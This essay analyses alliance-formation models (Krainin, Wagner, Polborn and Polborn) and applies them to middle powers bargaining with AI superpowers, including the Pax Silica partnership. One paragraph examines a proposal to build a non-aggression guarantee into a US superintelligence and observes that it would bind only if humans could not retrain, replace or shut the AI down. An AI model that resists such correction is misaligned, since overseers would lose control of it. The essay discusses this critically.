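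Capabilities of 5, 3 and 2 can illustrate both outcomes, although the calculations are not Krainin's. In this example, m is 3, war has no costs and nobody fights. An alliance obtains a share of the stakes equal to its chance of beating the outsider. The partners might split this share in proportion to capability, as before, or the middle power's partner might demand as much as it could expect to get by fighting the middle power for the whole share.

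| Middle power's partner | Alliance's share of the stakes | Middle power's payoff, split by capability | Middle power's payoff, split by chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second follower (3) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Leader (5) | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

If allies divide their gains according to capability, the middle power does better by joining the leader (bandwagoning). If the partner can instead use its full military advantage inside the alliance, the middle power gets only 6% of the joint gains with the leader, compared with 23% with the second follower. An alliance with the leader still obtains much more from the outsider, but the middle power's share is so small that it prefers to ally with the second follower against the leader (balancing).

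High decisiveness therefore has two opposite effects. It makes the leader a more useful ally, since an alliance with it is nearly certain to win, but also a more demanding one, since the middle power would be nearly certain to lose a quarrel with it. Which effect is greater depends on whether anything restrains the leader in dealing with its allies. The middle power would be drawn to a leader that could credibly promise to divide the gains in proportion to capability, and without that promise it would turn towards the second follower. Fear of what an ally will do after victory is a large part of this problem.

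In this example, the middle power's preferred partner also agrees to the alliance. With a split by capability, the leader would get 0.66 with the middle power and 0.62 with the second follower, so the leader and the middle power choose each other. With a split by chance of winning, the second follower would get 0.39 with the middle power and only 0.17 with the leader, so the two weaker powers choose each other.

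Krainin likewise finds that, under the model's assumptions, a stable state always exists. In the earlier case of 45, 30 and 25, no division was safe because a state could offer a partner any split it liked. In the example here, the partners' strength fixes the division, so the state left out can't win one of them over by offering more.

Krainin's condition also requires the payoff to move in only one direction, but it may rise and then fall. In the example with a split by capability, the middle power's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.26 as its partner's capability goes from 3 to 5. If the partner had 6 and the outsider only 2, the payoff would fall to 0.25. The alliance would already be almost certain to win, so the partner's extra strength would mostly increase its own share of the gains.

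A leader that is far ahead may also refuse to take an ally. Suppose the leader has a capability of 20, again with m = 3. It could obtain 98% by itself against the other two combined, but only 91% if it allied with the middle power and split the proceeds by capability. The middle power would accept the other 9%, since balancing would bring it less than 1%, but the leader has no reason to offer so much.

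### Alliances as insurance

None of these calculations allows for capabilities to change before a war starts. Wagner (2004), in *Bargaining, War, and Alliances*, extends the bargaining theory of war to three states that can form coalitions. Wagner argues that if states balance at all, they do so to reduce the risk from possible outside changes in military capability, such as a technical breakthrough by one of them.

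The bargaining ranges from the earlier sections suggest why states might need such a reason. At m = 3, the most that a leader of 5 could safely demand fell from 0.92 of the stakes to 0.70 when the two weaker powers could form a coalition, whether or not they had signed a treaty. A formal alliance may therefore add little as long as everyone's capability stays the same and the two can combine when they need to.

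An alliance is more useful if the leader might pull further ahead. If the leader's capability doubled from 5 to 10, the second follower's chance of winning a war alone would fall from 18% to under 3%, but with the middle power's help it would be 11%. If the second follower waits until after the change to look for help, the middle power may have already joined the leader.

Wagner concludes that balancing in this sense can be consistent with bandwagoning, and can even make it more likely. For example, a middle power might expect the second follower to grow from 3 to 6 and overtake a leader of 5, and so ally with the leader now for protection against that follower. An observer who looked only at current capabilities would call this bandwagoning, but the middle power's motive is the one Wagner gives for balancing.

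Wagner also argues that an international system can be stable without any balancing. A leader that sees no coalition against it therefore can't conclude that the others would accept any demand. It can't tell from the lack of an alliance whether they stayed apart because its demands are still low enough that neither needs help, or because they could never cooperate, in which case the leader could ask for more.

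Powell, Wagner and Krainin all treat alignment as a choice that depends on its expected consequences, so none of them needs a general law that weaker states oppose the strongest. They emphasize different consequences because their assumptions differ. Powell's third state can wait while others fight, so the aftermath of the war is important. Krainin's players settle without fighting, so their choice depends on how allies would divide the proceeds. Wagner's states care about how their capabilities might change later.

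Wagner and Krainin appear to contradict each other. Wagner ties balancing to the risk of outside changes in capability, but balancing alliances can form in Krainin's static model, which has no such changes. They may disagree partly because they mean different things by balancing. In Krainin's model, players ally to get more from a settlement now, while Wagner means allying to protect against a worse settlement later, and a state could do both with the same treaty.

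*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) drops the static assumption. It keeps complete information but allows any number of countries, whose military strength varies partly by chance over time. A model of AI powers probably also needs to drop complete information, since their capabilities can change within months and their rivals have trouble measuring them. Under those conditions, Wagner's insurance motive should be strong, but a government would also find it hard to tell which state it needs insurance against.

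## Why might the weaker powers fear each other more than the leader?

A middle power that helps a stronger follower defeat the leader removes the one state strong enough to hold that follower back. The middle power may then have to face its former ally alone. This commitment problem between allies can make a middle power prefer a demanding leader to a coalition that would probably win.

Polborn and Polborn illustrate the danger with Soviet politics after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, the heir apparent. He then drove out Kamenev and Zinoviev with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stood aside. By 1930 he had expelled these three allies from the politburo as well.

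Allied states turn on each other too. Of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, 12 had at least two members that fought each other afterward, according to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2021). Some of those later wars may have had little to do with the spoils of the first, but the figure is high enough that a middle power would be unwise to ignore the risk of fighting its own allies.

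### How distrust can keep the peace

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model this fear in *Coalition formation in non-democracies* (2008), which Polborn and Polborn take as their starting point. The members of a junta can form a coalition and eliminate everyone outside it, and the larger side always wins. Promises don't bind anyone after the fight, so some survivors can form a new coalition and eliminate the rest. Members look ahead, and none will join an attack if they expect to be eliminated later.

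Suppose that the leader has 45% of all capability, the second follower 30% and the middle power 25%. No division of the stakes among them is safe if deals are binding, but they can stay at peace if deals aren't, because the weaker member of any pair will refuse to join the stronger. The middle power won't join the second follower, which is stronger and would eliminate it afterwards. For the same reason, neither of them will join the leader.

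The leader benefits when the weaker powers fear each other more, even though any two of the three powers could together beat the third. If peace gives each state a share equal to its capability, as Polborn and Polborn assume, the leader keeps 45% of the stakes. Its Shapley value in a contest this decisive is only a third.

The argument fails if the two weaker states are exactly equal. If capabilities are 40, 30 and 30, the two weaker states can defeat the leader and then either share the stakes or fight each other at even odds. Either way, each expects half, more than the 30% it has in peace.

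With more than three players, the leader's safety depends on how capability is distributed among its rivals. Polborn and Polborn give the example of four players with capabilities of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three smaller players have 21 together, just enough to beat the leader. But the player with 11 could then eliminate the other two, who have only 10 together, so those two refuse to take part. None of the smaller players will join the leader either, because once any one of them was gone, the leader would be stronger than the rest combined.

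Suppose the same 21 is instead divided into 9, 8 and 4. The three can again beat the leader, but this time none of them could then dominate the other two. As in the trio with 45, 30 and 25, mutual distrust would keep the peace among them, so they have no reason to refrain from attacking the leader. The leader has 20 against 21 in both cases, but it loses everything only in this one. A leader may therefore be safer when one of its rivals is much stronger than the rest.

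### When either side could win

Polborn and Polborn keep this structure but make the result of each fight uncertain, using the contest function with the exponent m. They find that if m is above 1, the stronger of two surviving allies always prefers to attack the weaker. The middle power must therefore expect two wars, and its chance of winning both is

(F + M)^m / ((F + M)^m + L^m) × M^m / (M^m + F^m)

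where the first fraction is the allies' chance of beating the leader and the second is the middle power's chance of then beating its ally. It joins if the result is larger than its peacetime share. The table applies this test to two sets of capabilities, which also serve as the peacetime shares.

| Middle power, second follower, leader | Decisiveness (m) | Allies' chance against the leader | Middle power's chance against its ally | Chance of winning both | Middle power's choice |
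|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.239 | Refuse |
| 0.32, 0.33, 0.35 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.376 | Join |
| 0.32, 0.33, 0.35 | 50 | almost 1 | 0.18 | 0.177 | Refuse |

In the top row, the allies would probably beat the leader, but the middle power would clearly be more likely to lose the war with its ally that followed. It does slightly better by refusing to join and keeping its 0.25. When the three powers are almost equal, the middle power has a nearly even chance against its ally, so it joins. At m = 50, the ally's small advantage, 0.33 to 0.32, is enough to make the middle power refuse.

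If the allies together outweigh the leader, raising m makes them more likely to defeat it, but it also makes survival afterwards less likely. Among the nearly equal powers, the middle one joins the alliance at any m from just above 1 to about 24. When the three powers have strengths of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, the middle one refuses at every m above 1.

The second follower has no such doubts, because its chance of winning both wars is 0.42, 0.40 and 0.82 in the three rows, always more than its peacetime 0.33. Polborn and Polborn show that this holds generally when the two weaker players together outweigh the strongest, so it is the middle power's fear that prevents the coalition.

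That fear can give the leader leverage. In the last row, joining the coalition would be worth 0.49 to the middle power if it could trust its ally to divide the winnings in proportion to capability, and it would join at once. Because it can't, joining is worth only 0.177, and the leader could reduce the middle power's peace payoff from 0.32 to nearly 0.177 before it preferred the coalition. In the top row, the leader could take only about 0.01, since joining is worth almost as much to the middle power as peace.

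### Why refusing may not keep a middle power safe

The middle power can refuse to join a coalition, but it can't stop the second follower from attacking the leader alone. Once that war begins, the middle power can no longer choose peace, and the winner will attack it next.

With the nearly equal powers at m = 50, the leader would beat the second follower about 95% of the time. If the middle power waited, it would have to fight the winner and would have only a 0.02 chance of ending up with the stakes. Joining the second follower gives it 0.177, which is much worse than its peacetime 0.32 but is the best choice left. The second follower can foresee this, so it attacks, expecting help from an ally that had rejected the same war in peacetime.

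The same outcome can occur in a less extreme contest. With 45, 30 and 25 at m = 3, joining is worth 0.237 to the middle power, less than the 0.25 it has in peace but more than the 0.197 it would get by waiting. An attack by the second follower would again lead it to join, and the leader's expected share would fall from 0.45 to 0.35. Polborn and Polborn prove that a high enough m produces this outcome for any three unequal players when none has half of the total. Peace in the older model therefore depends on players being unable to make others join a fight.

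At lower values of m, the middle power can often call the second follower's bluff. With the three powers at 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42 and m = 2, waiting is worth 0.30 to the middle power, because whichever of the other two wins a fight between them might well lose the next one. The second follower would have only a 0.24 chance of beating both opponents in turn, so it would rather stay at peace.

But in that same case the two strongest powers can unite against the weakest. The second follower would prefer to partner with the middle power, which would give it a share of 0.42. When the middle power refuses, the second follower can turn to the leader and still get 0.34, slightly more than its peacetime 0.33, even though it expects the leader to attack it afterwards. The leader's expected share rises to 0.56, and the middle power is left with 0.10.

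The leader may not need a partner. If it attacked the middle power alone, the other follower would do best to wait and fight the winner. The leader would have a 0.46 chance of winning both wars, compared with its peacetime 0.42. Polborn and Polborn see this pattern in the end of Rome's Second Triumvirate. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC while Mark Antony stayed out, and later defeated Antony.

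A middle power that expects such an attack should reconsider the coalition it turned down, since 0.239 is much better than 0.10. Polborn and Polborn mostly assume that a player who refuses an offer can return to peace, but they acknowledge that a player may accept a poor offer if it expects worse to follow. The aftermath problem therefore protects a leader only while the middle power believes the leader will leave it alone. A leader that threatens its weakest rival could frighten that rival into the coalition it would otherwise have refused.

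### Do states face the same danger?

Polborn and Polborn designed their model for juntas, but they suggest some parallels with wars between states. On one reading of the First World War, Serbia and Austria started it to draw in Russia and Germany, which were less keen to begin a war but would join one already under way. Polborn and Polborn also mention the coalition of Germany and the Soviet Union, which were partners at the start of the Second World War and later fought each other.

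The biggest difference is that a defeated state, unlike a defeated junta member in the model, may lose a province or a market and carry on. This can reverse the middle power's decision. Suppose that, at m = 50, whichever ally lost the second war was guaranteed to keep 22% of the stakes. Joining the coalition would then be worth about as much to the middle power as peace, 0.32, and any larger guarantee would make the coalition attractive. The second follower would still gain a great deal from the coalition, so it would have no reason to object to the guarantee in advance.

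The model also ties a player's peacetime share to its capability, but a real state's share can be larger or smaller than its capability would suggest. In the nearly equal case at m = 2, joining is worth 0.376 to the middle power regardless of its current share, so it would refuse if it already had 0.40 of the stakes under the leader's rules. The model also rules out concessions, which states can make to avoid a fight.

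War destroys nothing in Polborn and Polborn's main model. They show that making war destructive can make the system less peaceful, because a war between two surviving allies becomes less attractive. In their example, the leader has 0.5, the second follower 0.4 and the middle power 0.1, with m = 2.2, and a fight between evenly matched sides destroys more than a one-sided fight. The leader can then attack the middle power with little destruction while the second follower stays out, because the leader and the second follower both know that a war between them would destroy too much. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.50 to about 0.525, and the second follower's from 0.40 to at least 0.44.

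Polborn and Polborn present these powers as stable when war is free, but their payoffs don't seem to support that. If the leader attacked the second follower, the middle power would get 0.035 by waiting and 0.023 by joining the defence, so it would wait. The leader would then have a 60% chance of defeating both rivals one after the other, which is better than the half it gets in peacetime. Stable trios may be even rarer in this model than the paper concludes.

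### What would make an ally safer?

Joining a coalition against the leader can be worthwhile for a middle power if it can still hurt its ally after the victory. Suppose the three powers have capabilities of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, with m = 2. After the leader's defeat, the ally with 0.33 would get 57% of the stakes by sharing them in proportion to capability, but would have a 64% chance of taking everything by fighting. The threat of damage worth a little more than 7% of the stakes would be enough to deter it. Joining would then be worth 0.283 to the middle power, more than its 0.25, but it would still refuse if the damage from fighting the leader exceeded 0.033.

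The deterrent must be stronger when the contest is more decisive. For the nearly equal powers at m = 50, the second follower would gain 0.32 of the stakes by turning on its ally, so deterring it would require threatening a loss at least that large. Nuclear weapons could inflict such a loss. But a middle power with its own nuclear weapons is also well protected against the leader, so it needs the coalition less.

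Shared control of assets instead limits what the second follower can use against its partner. Suppose that 0.04 of the second follower's 0.33 is in assets that both allies can use against the leader but neither can use against the other. Between AI powers, this might be a jointly run computing centre that either ally can shut down. The second follower would then have only 0.29 for a war with the middle power, whose chance of winning that war would rise from 36% to 43%. Joining would be worth 0.280 to the middle power, so it would accept. The second follower's chance of winning both wars would fall from 42% to 38%, but it would still do better than in peace.

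It could even gain by destroying that 0.04. The allies would be slightly weaker against the leader, but joining would still be worth 0.266 to the middle power and 0.36 to the second follower. Polborn and Polborn mention a model by Xinyu Fan (2019) in which players can likewise destroy some of their own power to make their commitments credible. Shared assets pose a difficulty because control over them has to last beyond the victory. A partner could seize a computing centre, or copy a trained AI model long before the alliance ended.

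The effect of such guarantees also depends on who can offer them. If every pair of states could trust each other to share the winnings in proportion to capability, both rivals in the 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42 case would prefer to ally with the leader. The second follower would expect 0.40 from an alliance with the leader and 0.37 from one with the middle power. The middle power would expect 0.30 with the leader and 0.28 with the second follower. Safeguards between allies hurt the leader when only its rivals have them, but a leader that could make binding commitments could use them to recruit either rival against the other.

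Leaving the defeated leader with some strength can also protect the middle power. If the leader kept a strength of 0.20 after the war and sided with the middle power in a later quarrel, the second follower's chance of winning that quarrel would fall from 64% to 35%. The leader can also hold the coalition together by remaining dangerous to both members. In the model from *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, the threat that a powerful defeated side will try to overturn the settlement can keep the winners at peace when they would otherwise fight.

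The article finds the same pattern in data on wars between former coalition partners. When power shifts within a winning coalition, its members are more likely to fight each other, but only if the defeated side is not too powerful. A middle power that worries about its ally therefore has reason to fight for limited aims and stop while the leader is still strong enough to worry them both.

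## What can a middle power charge for its support?

A middle power may be too afraid of the second follower to join it, but it can still benefit if the leader fears that it will. Both stronger powers want the middle power's help, and each wants to deny that help to the other, so the middle power can support whichever one offers more. The leader may then lose leverage even if it makes the better offer and never faces a coalition.

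### Two bidders and one seller

Suppose the leader, the second follower and the middle power have capabilities of 5, 3 and 2, and m = 1. To keep the auction simple, suppose also that war costs nothing, each side's share of the stakes equals its chance of winning, and both bidders keep their promises. By the earlier odds, the leader's side gets 0.70 of the stakes with the middle power's help, 0.625 if the middle power stays neutral and 0.50 if it joins the second follower. The second follower's side gets the rest.

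The swing is how much higher the leader's chance of winning is with a given state as an ally than with it as an enemy. Here it is 0.70 − 0.50, or 0.20. The leader will concede up to 0.20 for the middle power's support, because that would still leave it with the 0.50 it would get with the middle power against it. The second follower will also concede up to 0.20, since it gets 0.50 with the middle power's help and 0.30 if that help goes to the leader. The two limits are always equal in this model, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

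Competition therefore drives the price up to 0.20. If the leader wins the auction, its side gets 0.70 and it pays out 0.20, leaving it with 0.50. That is 12.5 points less than it would have if the middle power were neutral, and no better than if the coalition had formed.

At m = 1 the three states end up with 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the same as their Shapley values. In a more decisive contest, with m = 3, the middle power gets much more from the auction than its Shapley value of 0.15. The swing is 0.43, so the leader keeps 0.50, the middle power gets 0.43 and the second follower gets 0.07. The Shapley value is an average that includes deals in which the leader and the second follower combine against the middle power, whereas in the auction they only bid against each other.

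Both bidders would do better if neither made an offer. At m = 3, with the middle power neutral, the leader would get 0.82 and the second follower 0.18. But if one made no offer, the other could win the middle power's support with a small one and improve its own position, so an agreement not to bid would be hard to keep.

The middle power can charge less as the leader pulls ahead. At m = 1 the swing is the middle power's share of total capability, M / (L + F + M). For a leader of 20 facing the same two states, that is 2/25, or 0.08, and the leader keeps 0.80. At m = 3 the swing is only 0.013. If supporting the second follower meant fighting, the war cost of 0.1 used in earlier examples would exceed even a payment of 0.08. The leader could then ignore the threat and pay nothing.

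### What loyalty and neutrality are worth

The middle power may prefer one of the bidders for reasons other than payment, such as a shared political system or a long alliance. If, in the earlier example with the leader of 5 at m = 1, the middle power counts joining the second follower as a loss of 0.10, the second follower's highest bid of 0.20 is worth only 0.10 to it. The leader can then win by paying 0.10, and keeps 0.60.

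If the loss is 0.20 or more, the second follower can't win the auction at a price it is willing to pay, so the leader has no competitor and there is no longer an auction price. The middle power could still threaten to stay out, but its active help adds only 0.075 to what the leader would get if the middle power were neutral. How much of that 0.075 the middle power can collect depends on who makes the final offer. If the leader makes it, the leader needs to cover only the middle power's cost of helping.

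A middle power therefore gets less for its support if the leader knows it will stay loyal. A government that wants better terms needs to keep the option of changing sides, even if it hopes never to use it.

The swing is what the leader gains by keeping the middle power out of the second follower's alliance, plus what it gains by turning a neutral state into an ally.

| Leader's capability | Decisiveness (m) | Value to the leader of keeping the middle power neutral | Extra value of its active support | Swing |
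|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.322 | 0.105 | 0.427 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

In every row, most of the value to the leader comes from the middle power's neutrality. A leader of 20 at m = 1 gets about seven eighths of the benefit by keeping the middle power away from its rival. Such a leader might care far more about whether its partners also work with the other side than about what they contribute.

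The second follower puts the opposite values on the two parts. At L = 5 and m = 1, it would pay up to 0.075 to stop the middle power from joining the leader, and another 0.125 for active support. The middle power could therefore sell its neutrality to both, collecting 0.125 from the leader and 0.075 from the second follower. It would earn the same 0.20 as before without fighting for anyone. For this to work, each buyer would have to believe that the middle power would otherwise join its rival, and accept that the rival is paying too.

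### When middle powers compete

Suppose the larger side always wins, and the leader has a capability of 5, the second follower 4 and a single middle power 2. The leader wins 7 to 4 if the middle power supports it, and the second follower wins 6 to 5 if the middle power supports it instead. Because the middle power decides who gets the whole prize, the leader and the second follower will each bid up to all of it for that support. The leader ends up with nothing or close to it, even though it has the most capability.

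A second middle power of 2 changes this, because the leader needs only one of them to have 7 against at most 6. The second follower has to win over both. If it offered 0.7 of the prize to one and 0.3 to the other, the leader could win over the latter with a little over 0.3. The second follower's best option is to offer each of them half. The leader then gives one of them slightly more than half and keeps the rest, and the other middle power gets nothing. Each middle power has good reason to avoid being left out, so the leader may be able to offer even less.

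The leader does better still if the two middle powers sell one after the other. If the second follower buys the first middle power, the remaining one can decide the contest. Both sides then bid up to the value of the whole prize for it, so the second follower ends up with nothing whether or not it wins the bidding. It therefore has no reason to bid for the first middle power, and the leader can buy that power's support for almost nothing. The leader has then won, whatever the other middle power does.

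If the two middle powers bargain as a bloc of 4, the leader can no longer make them compete with each other. With the bloc's support, the leader would have 9 against 4, or the second follower would have 8 against 5. The bloc can therefore demand the whole prize, half for each member, which again leaves the leader with nothing.

These extreme results hold only if the larger side is certain to win. The next table compares, for the same four states, separate sales made one after the other with a joint sale.

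| Decisiveness (m) | Separate sales: each middle power gets | Separate sales: leader keeps | Joint sale: each middle power gets | Joint sale: leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Larger side always wins | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

At m = 1, pooling makes no difference, because each middle power adds the same amount to a side's chances whatever the other does. Pooling helps somewhat at m = 3, and it matters most when a leader needs only one supporter.

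But a bloc is vulnerable to defection exactly when it is most useful. If each member expects half of the prize, the leader can offer one of them 60%, win with its help alone, and keep 40%. Because the leader would get nothing if the bloc held, it could raise that offer to almost the whole prize. To rule out every such offer, the bloc would need a penalty for leaving worth about half of the prize.

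### Getting paid before it is too late

The auction assumed that bidders keep their promises, but a winner that can turn on its ally can also break its promise to that ally. With capabilities of 5, 3 and 2 and m = 3, a promise of 0.43 after victory would be worth only what the middle power could expect to get by fighting for it, which is about 0.06 from the leader and 0.11 from the second follower.

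To match the auction price, the leader would have to hand over about 0.37 in advance, and the second follower 0.31. The leader's figure is higher because its promises are worth less. If the leader alone could pay in advance, it would need to hand over just 0.06 to offset the second follower's more credible promises.

The form of the compensation matters as much as the amount. Giving a middle power capability, such as chips or weapons, can make it safer but also more likely to change sides. Suppose the leader transferred 1 unit of capability, leaving itself with 4 and the middle power with 3. If they then defeated the second follower together, the middle power's expected share would rise from 0.06 to 0.28, since it could now put up a reasonable fight against the leader. But it could expect 0.39 by joining the second follower instead, and the leader would have only a 23% chance against the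 two of them.

The leader would therefore prefer to pay in things that the middle power values but can't easily use against it, such as money, medicines or access to its market. It also needs some assurance that the middle power won't take the payment and do nothing. Paying in instalments reduces the risk to both. If the price is 0.20 and the leader pays it in ten equal parts as the support arrives, neither side risks more than 0.02 at a time. Instalments work only while the leader needs the next delivery. Once it has enough chips, or an AI system that can design and build them without foreign help, it has little reason to keep paying.

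A middle power that accepts access to a frontier AI model (one of the most capable available) in return for its support takes a risk, because the supplier can withdraw that access. Brookings gives an example from June 2026, when a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. During the suspension, a middle power that had supplied chips in return for access would have received nothing for its latest shipment.

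A copy of the leader's model would be harder to take back than access to it. But the copy would lose value as newer models appeared, and the leader might worry that the second follower would steal it or that the middle power would sell it. A data centre on the middle power's territory would give it some protection against being cut off, because its government could seize the chips in a dispute, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers for replacements.

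Forethought suggests a more drastic guarantee, which it credits to the AI Futures Project. Middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to its best AI, and would have "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. In the model, the threat works if the leader would lose more from the damage than it would gain by breaking the deal, but the threat would also have to remain credible. A government might hesitate to destroy the data centres of a nuclear-armed ally over a commercial dispute, and an American government that expected to become dominant would have strong reason to try to disable the switches first.

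Forethought's fallback is to build the guarantee into the AI. The United States would design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, while leaving it free to help Americans get rich. On the optimistic view, Washington would give up little, since conquering its allies isn't an important goal. But the guarantee would bind only if Americans couldn't retrain the system, replace it or destroy its computers, which would in effect give an AI permanent military and political power. Other governments would also struggle to verify the guarantee, because they couldn't learn from inspecting the AI's training who would win a struggle between it and the humans and other AIs around it.

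Without any such guarantee, a middle power that supports a leader is relying on the leader's goodwill. Researchers at the AI company Conjecture call this the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower will respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. They argue that the middle power also has little or no control over whether its patron avoids the extinction risks of very powerful AI. That risk makes a promise from either bidder worth less, even if the bidder is honest. They conclude that most middle powers should try to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, and they propose a coalition to do it.

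### How could a middle power raise its price?

Forethought advises middle powers to use America's need for their help against China, while it lasts, to get continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. It considers it unclear which of the two countries will develop superintelligence first, and which would win the industrial expansion that followed. If that is right, middle powers' support could have a large effect on the outcome.

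The hard part is getting the United States to give something in return. Forethought proposes that middle powers be willing to turn to China if the access the United States offers isn't good enough for their national security, and ultimately threaten to sell chips and semiconductor equipment there instead. This would bring the second bidder back into the auction. But the democracies Forethought is advising already work closely with the United States, so they are unlikely to carry out the threat. Forethought admits that the idea is well outside what governments would currently consider.

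Forethought also expects the United States to become economically dominant if nothing changes, perhaps producing 99% of the world's output. If capability were divided the same way, all the other states together could charge at most 0.01 at m = 1. Forethought's advice to bargain early makes sense on its assumptions, but a threat to help China is also more dangerous for the world if the race is close.

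A middle power can also try to make its help more valuable. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends that middle powers build up the industries that are bottlenecks in the AI economy, from chipmaking equipment to the factories that turn AI designs into products. He says they should also stop foreigners from buying up such companies cheaply, and modernise their factories to work well with AI. Otherwise, the United States could rebuild the same industries at home and stop needing its allies.

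Leicht also proposes that middle powers offer data centres in return for access. They would quickly build computing capacity for American companies, on condition that any model on sale in the United States was also on sale to them. He prefers contracts with the companies to agreements with Washington, which an unrelated dispute could end. If the US government later tried to block foreign access, the companies would have money at stake and would lobby for exceptions. This protects the middle power only to the extent that the companies can influence their government, and the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that their influence is limited.

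Building a frontier model of their own would give middle powers an alternative to both bidders. Leicht estimates that this would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. He doubts it will happen, because treasuries would have to fund it without a clear business case and the United States could deny the project the chips and coding tools it needed. The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan might also prefer separate deals with Washington, which would again leave them competing as sellers.

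Brookings, too, wants middle powers to have more bargaining power, but it warns them against using their supplies of chipmaking equipment and memory to apply pressure, because this would invite confrontation. It would rather they keep enough capacity of their own, and enough freedom to switch suppliers, that neither superpower can dictate terms. This seems compatible with the auction. A leader doesn't have to be threatened before it offers something for support, as long as it knows the middle power could manage without it. But a middle power that would never use its alternatives still gets no more than the loyal one did.

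Brookings notes that middle powers can obtain near-frontier Chinese models at very low cost because their developers publish them for anyone to run. This makes access to American models a weaker incentive for middle powers to support the United States. But China doesn't require users of its models to take its side in return, so the models are also a poor way for China to win their support.

Brookings also has a plan for selling jointly. Members of a middle-power group would get access to shared computing, models and intellectual property in proportion to what they contributed, and a supermajority would decide major allocations so that no single country could block them. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, but could not divert shared assets or accept deals that undermined the group's security. A member that left would lose subsidised computing and preferential access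 to the others' public contracts. EU authorities alone buy about 2 trillion euros of goods, services and works a year, so the loss could be considerable if governments committed a large share of that spending to the plan. But it is far from clear that the loss would outweigh a generous American offer to one member.

### Pax Silica

The United States has meanwhile organised many of these countries into Pax Silica, a partnership it launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and models. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration on 12 December, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed as the eighth and ninth. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the UAE among the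 countries that inaugurated it that day. Brookings counted 24 signatories by September 2026.

In the version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website, members support cooperation on investment security, protecting sensitive technologies and countering unfair trade. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't specify which technology, how much or by when.

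The December text that NE Global reproduces is more pointed. It opens with President Trump's call for American leadership, aims to reduce "coercive dependencies", and calls for networks free from the control of countries of concern. The version on the Lithuanian site leaves out Trump and the countries of concern, and refers to "excessive" rather than "coercive" dependencies. A country that trades heavily with China could more easily sign the softer version. Washington may have offered it to attract more members, but the two texts alone aren't enough to establish that.

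The European Union took longer to join Pax Silica. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that on 27 March 2026 its member states failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate entry, because France would have voted against it. France described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. The Commission wanted governments to join as a bloc, but Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually. By the time the bloc agreed on a position, it had lost some of whatever bargaining power it might have had.

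France's resistance produced concessions from Brussels. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* says that the Commission gave governments guarantees about how the initiative would work and what role they would have in it. Government representatives approved EU participation on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), which announced the signature on 25 June, mentions new opportunities for European business but no American payment or guarantee of access.

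Some members expect material benefits. Kazakhstan's government said that joining could bring investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. The Philippines plans a Pax Silica industrial hub, but Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that its government still has to develop the site to attract investors. The United States has a separate AI Acceleration Partnership with the UAE. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, praised that partnership at the June summit, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). If Washington is giving benefits in return for support, it may be doing so mainly through bilateral deals like this one.

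Washington also appears to be putting pressure on its partners. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a broader June statement on AI cooperation. *China Or US?*, in Outlook Business, recounts that the draft urges them to "choose deliberately" and warns that Pax Silica members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate problem was Kazakhstan, which had also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded by China in July with 29 members. Reuters could not establish whether or when the State Department would send the letter.

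The draft fits a leader that cares mostly about keeping others away from its rival. Kazakhstan, which borders China and supplies critical minerals, had acted like a neutral seller in the auction, collecting possible benefits from both bidders. Washington was considering making the sale exclusive. Brookings is more worried that, because the draft never names China, its ban on "duplicative" initiatives could also cover a separate group of middle powers. The United States could then use the same rule to stop its partners from selling jointly.

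On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other members (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom) signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and decided to set up working groups. Five were proposed, on subjects such as supply chains and the security of AI systems. The definition of sensitive technology includes knowledge and materials as well as chips.

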